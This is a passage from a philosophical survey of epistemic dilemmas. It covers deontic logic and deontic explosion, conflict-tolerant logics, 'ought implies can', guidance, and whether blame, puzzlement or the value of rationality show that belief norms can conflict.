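- Duality: P(A) if and only if ¬O(¬A). In words, a person may do something just in case she has no requirement not to do it.
- "Ought implies may": if O(A), then P(A).
- "Ought implies can": if O(A), then the person can do A.

The first four belong to standard deontic logic, as Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, set it out. The fifth is an addition, and stating it takes a further symbol for what is possible. (Hughes's guide lists it among the axioms. What standard deontic logic does imply is a special case, that nobody ought to do something self-contradictory.)

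The first derivation concludes that the woman ought to do everything:

1. O(Bp) and O(¬Bp).
2. By agglomeration, O(Bp and ¬Bp).
3. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so "Bp and ¬Bp" entails that she sells her house.
4. By inheritance, she ought to sell her house.

The same steps show that she ought to keep it. Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

The second derivation reaches a contradiction through "ought implies may":

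1. O(Bp).
2. So P(Bp), because ought implies may.
3. So ¬O(¬Bp), by duality.
4. But the dilemmist also accepts O(¬Bp).

The third goes through "ought implies can":

1. O(Bp) and O(¬Bp).
2. By agglomeration, O(Bp and ¬Bp).
3. She can't both believe p and not believe it.
4. So ¬O(Bp and ¬Bp), because ought implies can. This contradicts the second line.

Rejecting agglomeration stops the first and third derivations but not the second, which doesn't use it. Brink thought that paradoxes that don't rely on agglomeration give opponents of dilemmas a more secure foundation. Since the first two derivations have no principle in common, a dilemmist has to give up at least two principles. Hughes gives up agglomeration and "ought implies may".

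He doesn't think this is a serious drawback, because standard deontic logic already has well-known problems. For example, the philosopher Alf Ross noticed that, by inheritance, someone who ought to post a letter ought to post it or burn it. But the dilemmist also has to show that the repaired logic can still support ordinary reasoning about what people ought to do.

### Why "ought implies may" settles nothing

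Given duality, "she may believe p" just means that she has no requirement not to believe it. "Ought implies may" then means that if she ought to believe p, it is not the case that she ought not to. So although the principle sounds obvious, it is simply the claim that requirements never conflict in this way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this point in 1973 and suspected that the people who devised the axioms had "a certain ethical bias" against dilemmas.

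So the second derivation can't persuade anyone who isn't already convinced. The principle might still be true, and its appeal might be some evidence for it. Hughes explains the appeal by saying that most of our reasoning about requirements concerns cases without conflicts, where the principle works well. This explanation is plausible, but an opponent could equally say that the principle works well because it has no exceptions.

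Giving up "ought implies may" has an odd result. The woman ought to believe p, so by duality she is not permitted to refrain from believing it. She also ought not to believe p, so she is not permitted to believe it. Neither option is permitted, although she ought to take each. A dilemmist will reply that this is what it means to have no permitted response. One could instead keep "ought implies may" and give up duality, but then the woman is permitted to do something she ought not to do. Permission would mean very little, and Hughes regards duality as by far the most plausible of these principles.

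### Giving up agglomeration

Williams, van Fraassen and Marcus all rejected agglomeration to make room for moral dilemmas. Hughes gives an example of why it might fail. Suppose you promise Jack that you will meet him tomorrow but not Jill, and promise Jill that you will meet her but not Jack. Each promise seems to give you a requirement. By agglomeration, you would also have a single requirement to meet Jack but not Jill and to meet Jill but not Jack. Nobody can imagine fulfilling that requirement, so it is hard to see why we should think you have it.

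Hughes's guide adds an argument against agglomeration, based on a writer who knows that her book contains an error. She ought to believe each claim in it. Agglomeration would seem to imply that she also ought to believe that they are all true, which is surely wrong. But agglomeration implies only that she ought to hold all of the individual beliefs, which is possible. It implies that she ought to have the single belief that every claim is true only if we add the principle that people ought to believe whatever follows from several beliefs together.

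The example of the promises is better, but it doesn't show that agglomeration fails when requirements are compatible, and in those cases we rely on it. In *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, Lou Goble discusses an argument that comes from John Horty:

1. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service.
2. Smith ought not to fight in the army.
3. So Smith ought to perform alternative service.

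The law requires Smith to fight or serve, and his pacifist conscience requires him not to fight. By agglomeration, he ought to do both: fight or serve, and not fight. Doing both entails serving, so by inheritance he ought to serve. Without agglomeration, we cannot combine the two requirements, and this derivation fails.

People reason about belief in the same way. A juror might decide that the evidence rules out believing the defendant innocent, so she ought either to believe he is guilty or to suspend judgment. If she then decides that the evidence is too weak to justify believing he is guilty, she should be able to conclude that she ought to suspend judgment. If dilemmism made this inference invalid, it would damage epistemology well beyond the disputed cases.

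(Giving each source its own sense of "ought" doesn't help here. Neither the law nor Smith's conscience on its own requires him to perform alternative service, so the conclusion needs an "ought" that draws on both.)

### Why no ordinary logic will do

There would be a conflict if the woman ought to believe p and also ought not to believe p. Nair, in *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, proves that no logic can allow such conflicts and validate Smith's argument if it also lets us infer "she ought to do A or B" from "she ought to do A".

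1. Since she ought to believe p, she ought to believe p or sell her house.
2. She ought not to believe p.
3. So, by the same pattern as in Smith's argument, she ought to sell her house.

This proof derives the explosion again without explicitly appealing to agglomeration. It relies on two features of logical consequence. The first, monotonicity, means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more premises. The second, cut, lets us use what we have already derived as a premise in further derivations. Any relation on which true premises guarantee a true conclusion has both.

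A dilemmist therefore has to weaken the inference from "A" to "A or B", weaken Smith's argument, or use an account of good reasoning that lacks one of the two features.

### Logics that tolerate conflict

Consistent logics in which requirements conflict are easy to construct. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II* (Goble 2004) uses models with several normative standards, each of which ranks possible situations differently. Suppose one standard ranks situations by whether the woman avoids false beliefs and another by whether she believes rationally. She doesn't believe p in the best situations by the first standard, but she does in the best by the second. If she ought to do whatever at least one standard requires, she ought to believe p and ought not to. But no standard requires her both to believe p and not to believe it, or requires anything concerning her house.

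This answers the objection that dilemmas are logically impossible, but it doesn't show that the argument about Smith is valid. One standard requires him to fight or serve and another requires him not to fight, but neither by itself requires him to serve.

Goble also developed logics that restrict inheritance. In the simplest, when A entails B, O(A) implies O(B) only if A is also permitted, meaning that nothing requires the person not to do A. Agglomeration still implies that the woman ought both to believe p and not to believe it. But she isn't permitted to do both, so it doesn't follow that she ought to sell her house.

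The restriction blocks reasonable inferences even where nothing conflicts. If a cook ought to turn off the oven and lock the door, it no longer follows that she ought to lock the door without the added premise that she may do both. Smith likewise needs the added premise that he may serve without fighting before he can draw his conclusion. Strasser and colleagues object that deciding which permissions to add takes reasoning that the logic itself doesn't capture. That reasoning can also go wrong, because a conflict may be hard to spot in a complicated set of rules, and adding a permission that the rules exclude introduces a contradiction.

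Their own solution is a logic that treats requirements as free of conflict unless the premises show otherwise. When the premises contain no conflict, it has exactly the same consequences as standard deontic logic, so the conclusions about Smith and the cook both follow. The default makes the logic nonmonotonic, since a new premise can reveal a conflict and force us to withdraw a conclusion.

One could also stop the explosion by adopting a paraconsistent logic, which denies that a contradiction entails everything. Vaz and Maruchi, in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, argue that moral dilemmas are a proper use for such logics, unlike some other puzzles to which logicians have applied them. But if the dilemmist keeps agglomeration, the woman still ought both to believe p and not to believe it. The third derivation then works unless the dilemmist also rejects "ought implies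 can".

### Starting from reasons

Horty's default logic, which Knoks adapted, relies on the largest sets of demands that a person can meet together. In the simplified version that Nair uses, these are sets of things she has good reason to do. A review of Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways to get from reasons to requirements. The first says she ought to do whatever at least one of the sets supports, which allows requirements to conflict. The second is more cautious, like Knoks's rule that only what follows from every set counts as a requirement.

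Smith has good reason to fight or serve and good reason not to fight. These reasons are compatible, so they form a single set, which implies that he serves. The woman has reason to believe p and reason not to believe it. These are incompatible, so each forms its own set. On the first approach, she ought to believe p and ought not to believe it, but it does not follow that she ought to sell her house, because neither set supports that. Van Fraassen proposed an equivalent system in 1973, so philosophers who rejected agglomeration as a general rule never had to give it up for compatible requirements.

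The cautious approach avoids the dilemma, but its disjunctive answer doesn't carry over to cases in which norms require and forbid the same belief. In Sophie's case, that answer at least forbids her to let both children die. For the woman with the mug, the corresponding requirement is to believe p or not to believe it, which nobody can fail to do. The two norms together would therefore require nothing of her, and she could even believe that the mug is somewhere else without violating what they jointly require.

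Nair uses the first approach to explain good reasoning. On this account, we reason well if we treat our premises as good reasons and see what follows. Nair gives up cut, so although the woman's two requirements support the conclusion that she ought to believe p or sell her house, we can't then combine that conclusion, as a further reason, with her requirement not to believe p.

Some logicians consider such reasoning unstable, because its results depend on whether we started with a claim or derived it. The difference seems justified in this case, because the law gives Smith a choice between fighting and serving, while nothing gave the woman a choice between believing p and selling her house. That "or" appeared only because we weakened a requirement to believe p. The remaining drawback is that we have to keep track of how we reached our conclusions about requirements, even when we are sure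 they are true.

### Requirements that exceed a person's abilities

Even with a suitable logic, one may think it wrong to demand the impossible. Hughes can accept "ought implies can" in its usual form, because belief and the absence of belief are each possible for the woman, at least as far as logic is concerned. He has to reject a stronger principle about joint ability: if a person ought to do A and ought to do B, then she can do both. (With agglomeration, the usual form implies the stronger one.)

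The argument for "ought implies can" that Hughes finds most powerful comes from Peter Graham, who formulated it in 2011 but didn't endorse it. You are not morally required to end all suffering by snapping your fingers, but you would be if you could. The obvious explanation is that people are required to do only what they can.

Hughes constructs a version for belief:

1. Nobody is rationally required to believe all the logical consequences of what she knows.
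2. If someone were able to know all of those consequences, she would be rationally required to believe them.

Again, the obvious explanation is that rationality doesn't demand more than people can do. To make the second claim plausible, Hughes imagines a mind so powerful that every consequence is as obvious to it as 1 + 1 = 2.

But the second claim is doubtful. Many consequences are already as obvious as the facts about the view from a window, and people rightly ignore nearly all of them. A more powerful mind could believe more of them, but it isn't clear why it would have to. If people have a duty to form beliefs only about questions that interest them, that limit explains the first claim without appeal to ability.

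Hughes has a different reply to the principle about joint ability. He imagines a medic with a hundred poisoned patients and one dose of the antidote, who can cure any one of them but not all. It seems too demanding to say that for each patient, the medic is required to cure that patient, although this would be true with a hundred doses. The case supports a joint principle in ethics. But Hughes thinks the case's force comes from the large number of patients, and he finds a case with only two much less compelling. He can't see how norms of belief could ever demand a vast number of incompatible things.

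Hughes's later example about logical consequences seems to be such a case. A person could come to believe almost any simple consequence of what she knows, but she doesn't have time to believe them all. If the two claims about consequences support "ought implies can", they support the joint principle too. So he would do better to deny that a more powerful mind would have to believe everything it could infer.

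### What a person cannot do and what logic rules out

Hughes's guide also offers a counterexample to an epistemic "ought implies can". In it, someone is so paranoid that she can't help interpreting everything as a sign that a shadowy organization is out to get her. When a neighbor waves, she takes it as a signal to an accomplice. She can't do any better, but her beliefs still seem epistemically wrong.

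A defender of the principle could say that her beliefs are bad but violate no requirement, just as a broken clock is bad at telling the time. But it would be strange if a belief stopped violating the norm against ignoring one's evidence once the believer could no longer give it up, because her condition would then exempt her from the norms that explain what is wrong with it.

Still, the example supports dilemmism only indirectly. It is logically possible for the paranoid woman to believe that her neighbor is friendly. Most people with her evidence would believe it, and she might too after successful treatment. In a dilemma, by contrast, no possible person could meet all the requirements. One can therefore accept that requirements may exceed a person's abilities but deny that they may exceed what is logically possible.

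But the weaker restriction then needs a separate argument. The argument from logical consequences was about what people are intellectually able to do. If the case of the paranoid woman shows that intellectual inability doesn't cancel a requirement, then inability can't explain why people have no duty to believe every logical consequence. We would lose that argument's reason for thinking that logical impossibility cancels requirements.

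Another argument relies on Bart Streumer's view that a person is required to do something only if she has a reason to do it, and has a reason only if she can do it. Hughes replies that this doesn't rule out dilemmas, because the woman may have a reason to believe p and a reason not to without having a reason to do both. Suppose John's fingerprints are at the scene of a diamond theft, but an eyewitness picks out Jack. A detective who knows that the thief acted alone has a reason to suspect each of them and no reason to believe that both did it.

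David Copp argues that a morality that required the impossible would be unfair. Hughes answers that it seems just as unfair to require something of people who can't know that it is required. If fairness ruled out impossible requirements, it would also rule out unknowable ones, including the truth norm. Someone who already rejects the truth norm can accept that result. But fairness is also an odd standard for epistemic norms, because nobody decides what the evidence supports, and so nobody is treating the believer unfairly.

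The joint principle may simply seem obvious. Hughes suspects this is because people find it hard to separate breaking a rule from deserving blame. He cites a 2016 study by Vladimir Chituc and colleagues, who found that people tend to say someone has no obligation to do what she can't do, but only if she isn't to blame for her inability. If "ought" implied "can" by its meaning, it shouldn't matter how she came to be unable. But the study concerned ordinary inability, so it doesn't show what people think about requirements that are logically impossible to satisfy together.

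### Impossible demands and guidance

The complaint that moral dilemmas leave people without guidance applies to belief as well. "Believe it and don't believe it" is useless advice.

Hughes asks what a theory must do to count as giving guidance. One proposal is that whenever the theory requires something of a person, she must be in a position to know that it does. Another is that she must be able to do what it requires, since a doctor's instruction to give a patient morphine is no use to a nurse who has none. A third is that she must be able to do it because the theory requires it, not just by coincidence.

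He argues that these standards are too strict for any plausible theory. Williamson has argued that, for almost any condition, people can't always tell when it holds. Someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up gradually until noon will at some point be barely cold and unable to know it. If Williamson is right, people can't always know what a theory requires of them, whatever the theory says, and a person can't follow a requirement she doesn't know about.

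A looser standard would require a theory to give useful guidance only most of the time. Amia Srinivasan's example is the rule for the Seder, the Passover meal, to set one more place than there are guests. The rule is useful even though the host may not know how many guests will come, or may find that the children have hidden the cutlery. Dilemmism does well by this standard. It implies that people should suspend judgment about the next toss of a fair coin and believe what they can plainly see. It also gives them a reason to look for reliable sources, because misleading evidence can lead them into a dilemma. Hughes concludes that every workable notion of guidance is either too strict for any plausible theory to meet or loose enough for dilemmism to meet.

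He also compares dilemmism with theories that keep the truth norm and drop the rationality norm. When the woman looks at the replica, she can't know that the truth norm forbids her belief, so such a theory gives her no guidance either. Whenever dilemmism fails to give guidance because these two norms conflict, the truth norm alone fails too. And the theory that gives the most guidance may be a terrible one, since a rule like "Believe whatever you feel like believing" is easy to follow.

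These points work well when the believer can't know about the conflict, but less well when she can. There seems to be a third standard between Hughes's two options, which is that a person who knows everything a theory requires of her should be able to do it. Williamson's argument concerns requirements that people don't know about, so it doesn't show that this standard is too strict. A theory that includes only requirements people can jointly meet would satisfy it, but dilemmism does not, because Odegard's runner can know exactly what the norm requires and still be unable to comply.

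Christensen ranks the available responses, so he can advise Aisha to heed the warning about hypoxia even though her beliefs will still be flawed. A dilemmist who thinks that neither requirement takes precedence has no such advice to give. This is a disadvantage if epistemic norms are meant to guide people's beliefs. It matters less if they are meant for judging which beliefs are in order, since a theory that gave the runner advice would then be better only if she could believe something without fault.

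## Blame, regret and the value of rationality after an unavoidable failure

A dilemmist who has no advice for the runner may still think the right reaction to her failure shows she was in a dilemma. Defenders of moral dilemmas treat guilt, regret or the need to apologize, which they call residue, as evidence of a dilemma, and some epistemologists have looked for a similar residue when the failure is one of belief.

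### Guilt and regret

The moral argument goes back to Williams's 1965 paper. In its usual form, applied to Sophie, it runs as follows:

1. Whichever child Sophie saves, it will be fitting for her to feel guilty about the other.
2. Guilt is fitting only if a person has done something wrong.
3. So Sophie does something wrong whichever child she saves.

In *Conceptual Limitations, Puzzlement, and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Deigan (2023) describes how opponents have rejected each premise. Terrance McConnell rejected the first, suggesting that regret is the appropriate feeling in such cases. Conee rejected the second. He thought guilt could be fitting when someone has broken a prima facie duty, one that other duties can outweigh, even if she did nothing wrong all things considered.

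Williams put his argument in terms of regret, which makes it easier to accept that the feeling is fitting but harder to infer that anyone did wrong. Suppose a doctor promises to go to her daughter's concert, but an emergency keeps her at the hospital. She regrets missing the concert, although she was right to stay with her patient. If the school had cancelled it, her promise would have required nothing, and she would have no broken promise to regret. Kahn (2011), in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*, uses this difference between a cancelled obligation and an outweighed one to explain why regret can be appropriate.

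Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. The natural explanation is that the reason concerned something valuable, here the daughter's evening, which was lost even though the doctor decided well. But this explains the doctor's regret without supposing that she did wrong.

Defenders of dilemmas can reply that Sophie feels much worse than the doctor, and that her feeling is about what she herself did. But a person can feel this way without having broken any requirement. Williams later described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible about what he did, and we would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. So the residue argument is suggestive at best, even in ethics.

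### Greco's argument about trust

Guilt looks even less promising as a sign of epistemic failure. Someone who believes out of prejudice that a neighbor committed a terrible crime may owe him an apology, but the art thieves owe nobody an apology for believing that their replica is a Brueghel.

Daniel Greco considers a more suitable residue in "On the Very Idea of an Epistemic Dilemma". He suggests that to blame someone epistemically is to withdraw trust in her as a source of information, either partially or only on some topics. For example, a man might stop asking his brother about medicine but still trust his directions.

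Greco then argues that nobody can be in a situation where such blame is appropriate whatever she believes. He relies on a principle called Reflection, that a person's present beliefs should match her best estimate of her future beliefs. If a traveler thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her 90% or 30% confident of rain, she should be 60% confident today. (The principle needs exceptions, since someone who expects to be brainwashed shouldn't adopt the resulting beliefs in advance.)

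Hughes sets out the argument with a friend called Dylan:

1. To blame someone epistemically is to withdraw trust in her as a source of information.
2. Your present beliefs should match your best estimate of your future beliefs.
3. Today you trust Dylan, and you believe that vitamin C prevents colds because she says so.
4. You know that tomorrow she will face an epistemic dilemma, so you will have to blame her whatever she believes.
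5. You therefore know that tomorrow you will stop trusting her and stop believing what she said about vitamin C.
6. She hasn't done anything wrong yet, so you can't blame her today, and you go on believing it.
7. Your present belief then doesn't match the one you expect to have, which violates Reflection.

Suppose Dylan's word has raised your confidence about vitamin C from 20% to 90%. If you know that you will be back at 20% tomorrow, Reflection requires you to be at 20% today. But you would then be holding a mistake against her that she hasn't made. Greco concludes that epistemic blame can't be unavoidable, and that if dilemmas require unavoidable blame, there are none. (Hughes notes that Greco is officially neutral about dilemmas, though sceptical.)

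### Hughes's objections

Hughes first denies step 6, because withdrawing trust isn't blame in the ordinary sense. A man whose grandfather develops dementia stops relying on what his grandfather says, but feels only pity for him. It may be wrong to resent people for things they haven't done, but it can be sensible to stop relying on them in advance. If you know that Dylan will watch an episode of the conspiracy show *InfoWars* tonight and believe all of it, you can stop trusting her now. Greco himself says similarly that if a person would believe in homeopathy were she ever to consider it, her poor judgment is already a reason not to rely on her about medicine.

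Hughes's second objection is that the argument would abolish every epistemic norm. The dilemma in step 4 can be replaced with an ordinary mistake, such as believing something against the evidence. If you know that Dylan will make this mistake tomorrow and you may not withdraw your trust today, you again violate Reflection. By Greco's reasoning, there would then be no norm against believing something against the evidence.

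You should already be less than 90% confident about vitamin C, even if you aren't certain that she will make the mistake. If there is a 30% chance that she will, and you will otherwise keep trusting her as you do now, your expected confidence is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%.

The third objection concerns animals. Hughes thinks that epistemic norms apply to octopuses, as they do to lobsters, even though nobody relies on octopuses for information and so nobody can withdraw trust from them. To block the reply that other octopuses could trust them, he imagines a creature so solitary and strange that no other creature could trust it. This objection seems weaker than the first two, because Greco could ask whether it would make sense to rely on the creature's beliefs if we could find out what they were. That question has an answer even if no other creature can trust it.

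### What survives of the argument

Part of Greco's argument survives these objections. Suppose you are 80% confident that Dylan is a reliable thinker, and she is equally likely to respond to tomorrow's question in either of two ways. If one response would lower your confidence to 70%, the other must raise it to 90%, because the two must average 80%. You can't coherently expect to trust her less whatever she does, because if you expected that, you should already trust her less.

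Sometimes we should trust a person less after a failure they couldn't avoid. Hughes describes Jamie, who is so vain that women's neutral expressions look flirtatious to him. If he believes the women are flirting, we shouldn't trust him about who is attracted to him. If he ignores what he sees for no reason he could give, we shouldn't trust him about what is going on around him. Hughes concludes that withdrawing trust is appropriate whatever Jamie does. But Jamie's vanity is already a reason to distrust him before he responds. Without such a prior flaw, being in a dilemma is no sign of unreliability, since even the best thinkers would fail.

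The most discussed dilemmas involve people with no such flaw. We would probably trust Aisha more after seeing her heed the warning about hypoxia. We would also keep trusting a thief who believes he has a Brueghel, as Hughes agrees. If a dilemma requires an unavoidable loss of trust, these cases are not dilemmas.

Hughes therefore denies that residue is the mark of a dilemma. Christensen keeps the word "residue" but separates it from blame, pointing out that we don't blame people with schizophrenia for their delusions, although the delusions are irrational. On his view, the residue of Aisha's best response is just the remaining imperfection in her beliefs. This view is consistent, but it can't help show that she is in a dilemma, because anyone who doubts that she breaks a requirement will also doubt that her beliefs are imperfect in the relevant way.

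Greco worries that without some independent sign of failure, dilemmists and their opponents disagree only about words. Hughes replies that we can also test a norm by what it explains. He asks, for example, why people should be rational if there is nothing wrong with believing what they don't know.

### Puzzlement and missing concepts

Deigan proposes a different sign, puzzlement. His examples are people who lack a concept they need to make sense of their evidence.

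In a well-known psychological test, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks where she will look for it. On the traditional interpretation, children younger than about four point to the box because they don't yet have the concept of a false belief. (Deigan is sceptical of this interpretation, but his argument needs only a possible child like this.)

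Suppose three-year-old Francine then sees Sally look in the basket, seem surprised, continue searching, and stop happily when she finds the marble in the box. An adult would think that Sally wanted the marble and falsely believed it was in the basket. Francine can't think this. As far as she can conceive, Sally believed that the marble was in the box, which leaves four options:

- She can believe that Sally wanted the marble. But then Sally would have gone straight to the box.
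- She can believe that Sally didn't want it. But then Sally wouldn't have been so pleased to find it.
- She can suspend judgment about whether Sally wanted it. But then she leaves open two possibilities that her evidence rules out.
- She can reject both possibilities. But then her beliefs are inconsistent.

Deigan assumes that people ought to reject whatever their evidence conclusively rules out, and that they ought to be consistent. Francine can meet each of the resulting demands separately, so they don't violate "ought implies can" in its usual form. But she can't meet them all together, because she can't reach the one faultless answer.

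Deigan gives a second example from mathematics. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose someone claims to have a numbered list of all the decimals between 0 and 1. We can write a new decimal one digit at a time. Its first digit is 5, unless the first decimal on the list has a 5 in that place, in which case it is 6. We choose the second digit in the same way, using the second digit of the second decimal, and so on. The new decimal differs from every decimal on the list. So no list can include them all, and there are more decimals than whole numbers.

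Deigan's character George follows each step of the proof but can never grasp the idea of infinities of different sizes. He can believe that the conclusion is true, whatever it means, but that isn't the same as believing the conclusion. A student who is merely confused by the proof is better off, since she can learn the concept with some teaching.

Opponents of dilemmas might reply that what counts as evidence for someone depends partly on the concepts available to her. Then Sally's failure to go straight to the box wouldn't be evidence for Francine that Sally didn't want the marble, and Francine could believe without fault that Sally wanted it. Deigan accepts that this description is tenable and may give Francine the same advice as a dilemmist would, but he thinks puzzlement can help distinguish the two views. Whichever option Francine takes, it makes sense for her to be puzzled by what Sally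 did, while an adult would have no reason to be.

### Whether fitting puzzlement reveals a failure

Deigan suggests dilemmists could say that puzzlement is fitting only if a person has broken an epistemic requirement. This works well for some examples. Someone who calculates that her monthly electricity bill should be $40,000 is rightly puzzled until she finds her mistake. Someone whose deepest convictions turn out to contradict each other is rightly puzzled too. Without the mistake or contradiction, the puzzlement would be out of place, like guilt in someone who has done nothing wrong. Deigan adds that puzzlement is less comfortable than curiosity and pushes people to correct something in their own thinking.

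Greco suggested a counterexample to Deigan. Henrietta throws a cupful of sand into the air and by coincidence it lands in the shape of a smiling face. She doesn't know it is a coincidence, so she is naturally puzzled, although she seems to have reasoned perfectly well.

Deigan replies on the dilemmist's behalf that Henrietta's puzzlement is justified but not strictly fitting. She has good reason to think she is missing an explanation, but no such explanation exists. Similarly, a man may be justified in being angry with an acquaintance because a reliable source has told him that she insulted him, but if she never did, he has nothing to be angry about.

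The reply doesn't work when there is something to miss. By the late nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. They looked for an undiscovered planet that could explain this but didn't find one. The true explanation was general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The astronomers were right, in the strictest sense, to be puzzled, because their theory of gravity was wrong. But an astronomer who measured carefully and suspended judgment about the cause doesn't seem to have broken any requirement.

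Deigan has defended a norm that might apply here, on which anyone who wonders about a question must be able to think of at least one possible answer she hasn't ruled out. An astronomer who had run out of explanations would violate it. But she could comply by no longer wondering about Mercury, or by ruling out fewer answers than her evidence warranted, and neither would make her a better astronomer. It seems more natural to say that fitting puzzlement reveals a gap in someone's understanding, which may or may not be due to a mistake. If so, Francine's puzzlement shows what everyone already agreed, that she is missing something.

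Puzzlement would also be of little help in most of the other proposed dilemmas. As Hughes observes, the art thieves have no reason to be puzzled about whether they have a Brueghel, and a pilot who has been warned about hypoxia can think of several answers that she hasn't ruled out. Beliefs that make themselves false may be an exception.

Deigan doesn't think the argument is decisive, and claims only that dilemmists about belief are about as well placed as dilemmists in ethics. He also sees a practical use for unavoidable puzzlement. Marcus thought that recognizing moral dilemmas gives people a reason to arrange their lives so that fewer arise. Likewise, finding that every available answer to a question is puzzling can show inquirers where they need a new concept. The astronomers could have learned from Mercury that they needed one, whether or not they had broken a requirement.

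### Dilemmas without anguish

Some opponents argue that dilemmas cause anguish, so the thieves, who are celebrating, aren't in one. They contrast the thieves' case with the agonizing choices faced by Sophie and by Agamemnon, who in Euripides's play must sacrifice his daughter or let his army starve.

The thieves feel no anguish partly because, like the woman with the replica mug, they can't know about the conflict. Clayton Littlejohn points out that the objection therefore seems to assume that a person can be in a dilemma only if she can know it. Williamson argues that people can't always tell when they are cold, or when almost any other condition holds, which gives us a reason to doubt that assumption.

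People often don't much mind when they can tell that they have broken an epistemic norm. Hughes suspects that some of his beliefs about ancient Egypt may go against his evidence, and this doesn't trouble him, though the norm to follow the evidence still applies to those beliefs. Moral conflicts can be just as undramatic. Someone who has promised to water two neighbors' plants at the same time won't be in agony, whether or not she is in a dilemma. The anguish in the famous cases seems to come from what is at stake.

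Epistemic cases can also involve some tension. Williamson says that the mathematician whose colleagues dispute her proof is likely to feel torn. He thinks that small children and animals can have the same kind of conflict without feeling torn.

These replies answer the objection, but if strong feelings depend on the stakes and on what a person knows, then Sophie's guilt is also less reliable evidence that she did wrong. A dilemmist can't dismiss the thieves' good mood as irrelevant and then rely heavily on how people feel in other cases.

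### Whether rationality is always valuable

In *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*, Smithies offers an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's reactions:

1. There is always some value in being epistemically rational.
2. To be epistemically rational is to satisfy all the requirements of epistemic rationality.
3. In a dilemma, it is logically impossible to satisfy them all.
4. Nothing in a logically impossible scenario has any value.
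5. So in a dilemma there would be no value in being epistemically rational, which contradicts the first claim.

The argument applies only to conflicts within rationality, such as Aisha's and Mabel's. The woman with the replica mug can be perfectly rational, and her trouble comes from the truth norm.

Christensen replies that rationality comes in degrees. More happiness is better than less even if there is no limit to how happy someone could be, and an efficient car is better than a wasteful one even if perfect efficiency is impossible. Likewise, more rational beliefs can be better than less rational ones even when nobody can be perfectly rational.

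Hughes doubts that Christensen's reply answers Smithies's argument, because Smithies could agree with all of it. Smithies's first claim, read together with the second, is about satisfying every requirement, not about getting closer to doing so. Hughes is right that Christensen hasn't shown the argument to be invalid, but the examples do weaken the case for the first claim. Nobody could have the largest possible sum of money, because there is no largest number, but it doesn't follow that money is worthless or that there must be a largest sum after all. When people say that rationality is always valuable, they may ordinarily mean only that it is always better to be more rational.

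That weaker claim is true even in a dilemma in the strong sense. Suppose none of Mabel's three main responses is better than the others. She would still do worse by believing that the cook did it while accepting that the clues point only to the vicar, because she would be both incoherent and at odds with her evidence.

Smithies considers and rejects a similar retreat, the view that rationality is valuable only insofar as it is possible. He thinks any adequate theory should describe epistemic rationality as always valuable. But a dilemmist can say that getting closer to rationality is always valuable, and Smithies would need a further reason to insist that perfect rationality is too.

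Hughes attacks the fourth claim instead. A recreational drug may make someone happy but damage her health. There is value in taking it and value in not taking it, so Hughes asks why there wouldn't be even more value in doing both. This is less convincing than Christensen's reply, because the example shows that each option has something in its favor, which Smithies can accept, but not that doing both, which is impossible, would be good.

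Christensen also recalls Robert Nozick's example of a mother who has excellent evidence that her son committed a horrendous crime, but who would be emotionally destroyed if she believed it. Suppose she could make herself believe that he was innocent. Doing so would be epistemically irrational, and not doing so would be practically irrational. One could argue, in the same way as Smithies, that being rational in every respect always has value, so such conflicts are impossible. Smithies would presumably reject that argument, since he allows that other values can conflict with epistemic rationality and outweigh it. He would then have to explain why perfect epistemic rationality must always be possible when perfect rationality overall isn't.
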